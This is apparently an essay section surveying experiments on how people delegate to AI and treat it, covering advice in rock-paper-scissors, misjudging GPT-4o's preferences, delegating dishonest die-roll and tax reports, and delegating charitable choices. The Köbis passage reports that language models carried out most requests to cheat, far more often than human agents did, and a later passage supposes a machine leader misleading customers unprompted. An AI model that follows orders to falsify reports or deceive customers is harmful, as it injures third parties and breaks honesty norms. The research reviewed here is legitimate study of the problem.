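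The colder reactions disappeared when people couldn't tell whether a human or the AI was deciding. They treated the unknown partner like a human, even though they expected others to use the AI. Players who could delegate to the AI did so in 38% of decisions when the other player would know and in 41% when the other player wouldn't. The 647 judges could not reliably identify ChatGPT's decisions except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. They identified it more often when they read its reasons, because it tended to justify its choices in technical language.

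Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found that people punished others for using a language model in a task, and punished them more the more they had relied on it. People who only reported that they hadn't used one were punished more harshly than people who actually hadn't. Such punishment gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, but this secrecy may lead colleagues to distrust even an employee who does all her own work.

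### Advice about what an opponent will do

A machine can also advise a person who makes the final strategic choice. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, gave 88 people an algorithm's advice during 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents who had none. No strategy can beat an opponent who chooses at random, but people fall into patterns, such as repeating a choice that has just won, and the algorithm looked for these. In each round, players made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided whether to switch.

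Players rejected about half of the recommendations that contradicted their own choice, slightly more in the second half of the game (51.3%) than in the first (49.0%). Those who had seen more bad advice early on tended to reject more later, while those who had seen more good advice tended to follow it. Acceptance did not generally recover after a bad start. The gap in rejection rates between players who rejected a lot of advice and those who rejected little widened during the game.

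They also judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves. After following its recommendation, they were more likely to reject the next one if they had drawn than if they had won. After rejecting its recommendation, they were just as likely to reject the next one whether they had drawn or won. Even a loss then did little to change their behaviour unless they could see that the algorithm's choice would have won.

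Luck must have played a large part in those early impressions. Always following the advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%, or about two extra wins in 50 rounds. Over the first five rounds, the advantage is only about a fifth of a win, far too little to notice. A player whose algorithm happened to fail three times in a row learned almost nothing about its quality. (She may have learned a little about her opponent, since some people are harder to predict than others.)

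### Assuming that a machine wants what its user wants

Unlike rock-paper-scissors, where everyone agrees on what winning means, many strategic choices depend on preferences, such as how much risk to take or how generous to be. A person who delegates these choices has to guess which preferences the machine will act on. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment in which 300 Americans made nine choices about bets, delayed payments, gifts to strangers and games with other people. They then predicted what a chatbot (GPT-4o) would choose on average for a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

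For every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected GPT-4o to choose much as they did themselves, so someone who gave generously predicted that it would too. In a later experiment, 300 other people projected their preferences onto human strangers to a similar extent, but their predictions were more accurate because the strangers were more like them than GPT-4o was. People with more experience of generative AI were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

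He and colleagues use an economic model to show that such mistakes lead people to delegate too much. The model also implies that bringing an AI closer to what people want can leave them worse off. Suppose a manager has to set a training budget, and her loss is *x*² if she misses the right figure by *x* units. Studying the question would give her the right figure but take time worth 20. Reusing last year's budget would give her an average loss of 16. The AI always sets the budget too high, and she believes its error is half its actual size.

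| AI's true error | Loss she expects if she delegates | What she does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20.25 | Reuses last year's budget | 16 |
| 7 | 12.25 | Delegates | 49 |

The improved AI is still much worse than last year's budget, but it is now good enough that she mistakenly delegates to it. If she knew its true error, she wouldn't delegate to it before or after the improvement. Someone who wrongly assumes that the AI shares her unusual preferences can make the same kind of mistake. A person with very unusual preferences may be less likely to make it, because even she can see that the AI probably won't choose as she would.

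The experiment measured predictions but not delegation, so the losses from delegating are derived from the theoretical model. GPT-4o also had no information about the individual users. A machine given a manager's plans from the past ten years might match her preferences better, though she could still overestimate how closely it matches them.

### Letting the machine do the cheating

People may also delegate to avoid making a choice themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with die rolls in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

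| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same whether participants had to delegate (597 people) or could choose to (801 people). Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to deniability, because a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. The dial makes honesty look rare because only people who turned it all the way to accuracy counted as honest, but the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the false reports instead.

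Deniability probably isn't the whole explanation. Honesty also fell by 20 percentage points among people who wrote exact rules, and they could hardly deny what they had asked for. The researchers had not expected this drop, and their questions about participants' moral feelings didn't clearly explain it.

In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to human and machine agents. In the die-roll task, they did not ask machines to cheat more often than humans. In a tax task, they asked machines to cheat only slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for humans. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

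The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on false reports, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most. But somebody has to write such a ban for each task, and a manager who wants the cheating has no reason to write one.

### Handing over a moral choice

Hüholt and Szech studied a choice from which their 5,639 participants had nothing to gain. The options were a $5 donation for a mosquito net, which would protect one child from malaria, and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Participants could make the choice themselves or hand it over, some to an AI and others to another participant. Those who handed it over would not learn the outcome.

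In the first experiment, 17% of participants delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people still preferred to keep control, and more than 70% of those offered an AI decided for themselves.

Hüholt and Szech think people use the AI to shift responsibility. In their second experiment, some participants made a choice about a real donation, while others knew their choice was hypothetical. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (29.7% versus 25.9%), but delegated to a person less often (15.9% versus 20.7%). Those who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5 versus 2.63). Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. This suggests that people talk themselves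 into a better opinion of the AI when they want to hand it a difficult choice.

The reasons people gave in the first experiment are harder to fit into this account. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would decide better and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. People may have been hiding their motive from themselves, as Hüholt and Szech believe, or they may have thought that an AI would weigh up two charities better than a random stranger. The difference in ratings supports the first interpretation, but it is small.

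### What a machine leader could expect

These experiments suggest that a machine leading a group shouldn't rely on people to return favours. Suppose it lends the recruiter's two best assistants to the head of training in March, and its plan depends on him lending staff back during the busy hiring season. He may keep his staff even if he is sure that the machine means well. In theory, a machine with enough credibility needs little authority, but more credibility wouldn't help if he already trusts it. The machine would do better to make the second loan part of the original plan, with a human manager ready to enforce it, or to choose plans that benefit him anyway. In the stag hunt, where people did best for themselves by cooperating with a cooperative partner, they cooperated with machines nearly as much as with humans.

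The lower agreement in the planet game is more worrying for a strategist, because a strategist's plan is useful only if people can predict one another. But players in that game couldn't announce their choices in advance, and announcing choices is a strategist's main job. Messages doubled cooperation with S#, though its partners didn't know it was a machine. Karpus and colleagues also describe an experiment by Whiting and colleagues in which people knew they were playing with a robot, and the robot could talk. People cooperated with the robot less than with each other, but their games with it produced more efficient cooperation than games between people.

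Machines may also improve how people in a group treat one another. Karpus and colleagues cite work by Shirado and Christakis in which a few bots helped groups coordinate and cooperate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit from delegation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. How one person responds to one machine is therefore a poor guide to how people in a whole department will respond.

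A machine leader could also weaken a check on dishonest orders. If a director tells a human sales manager to reach a profit target at any cost, the manager may refuse to mislead customers. A machine given the same target might mislead them without the director asking it to. However, Köbis and colleagues tested machines that carried out instructions, not machines that gave orders to people.

None of these experiments put a machine in charge of anyone. Most participants were anonymous, many met their partner only once, and the stakes were small, at most $2 in Karpus's trust game. At work, the head of training would have to see the recruiter the next morning, and the machine could have a record that he hadn't returned her assistants. That should make exploitation less common, but he could also gain much more from it than a dollar or two.

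Several of the machines in these studies are also out of date. Distrust may fade as people use better ones, and a newer model might have picked the popular planet more often. But Karpus's participants already expected the AI to cooperate and felt little guilt about exploiting it, and a more capable AI wouldn't necessarily make them feel guiltier or treat it better.
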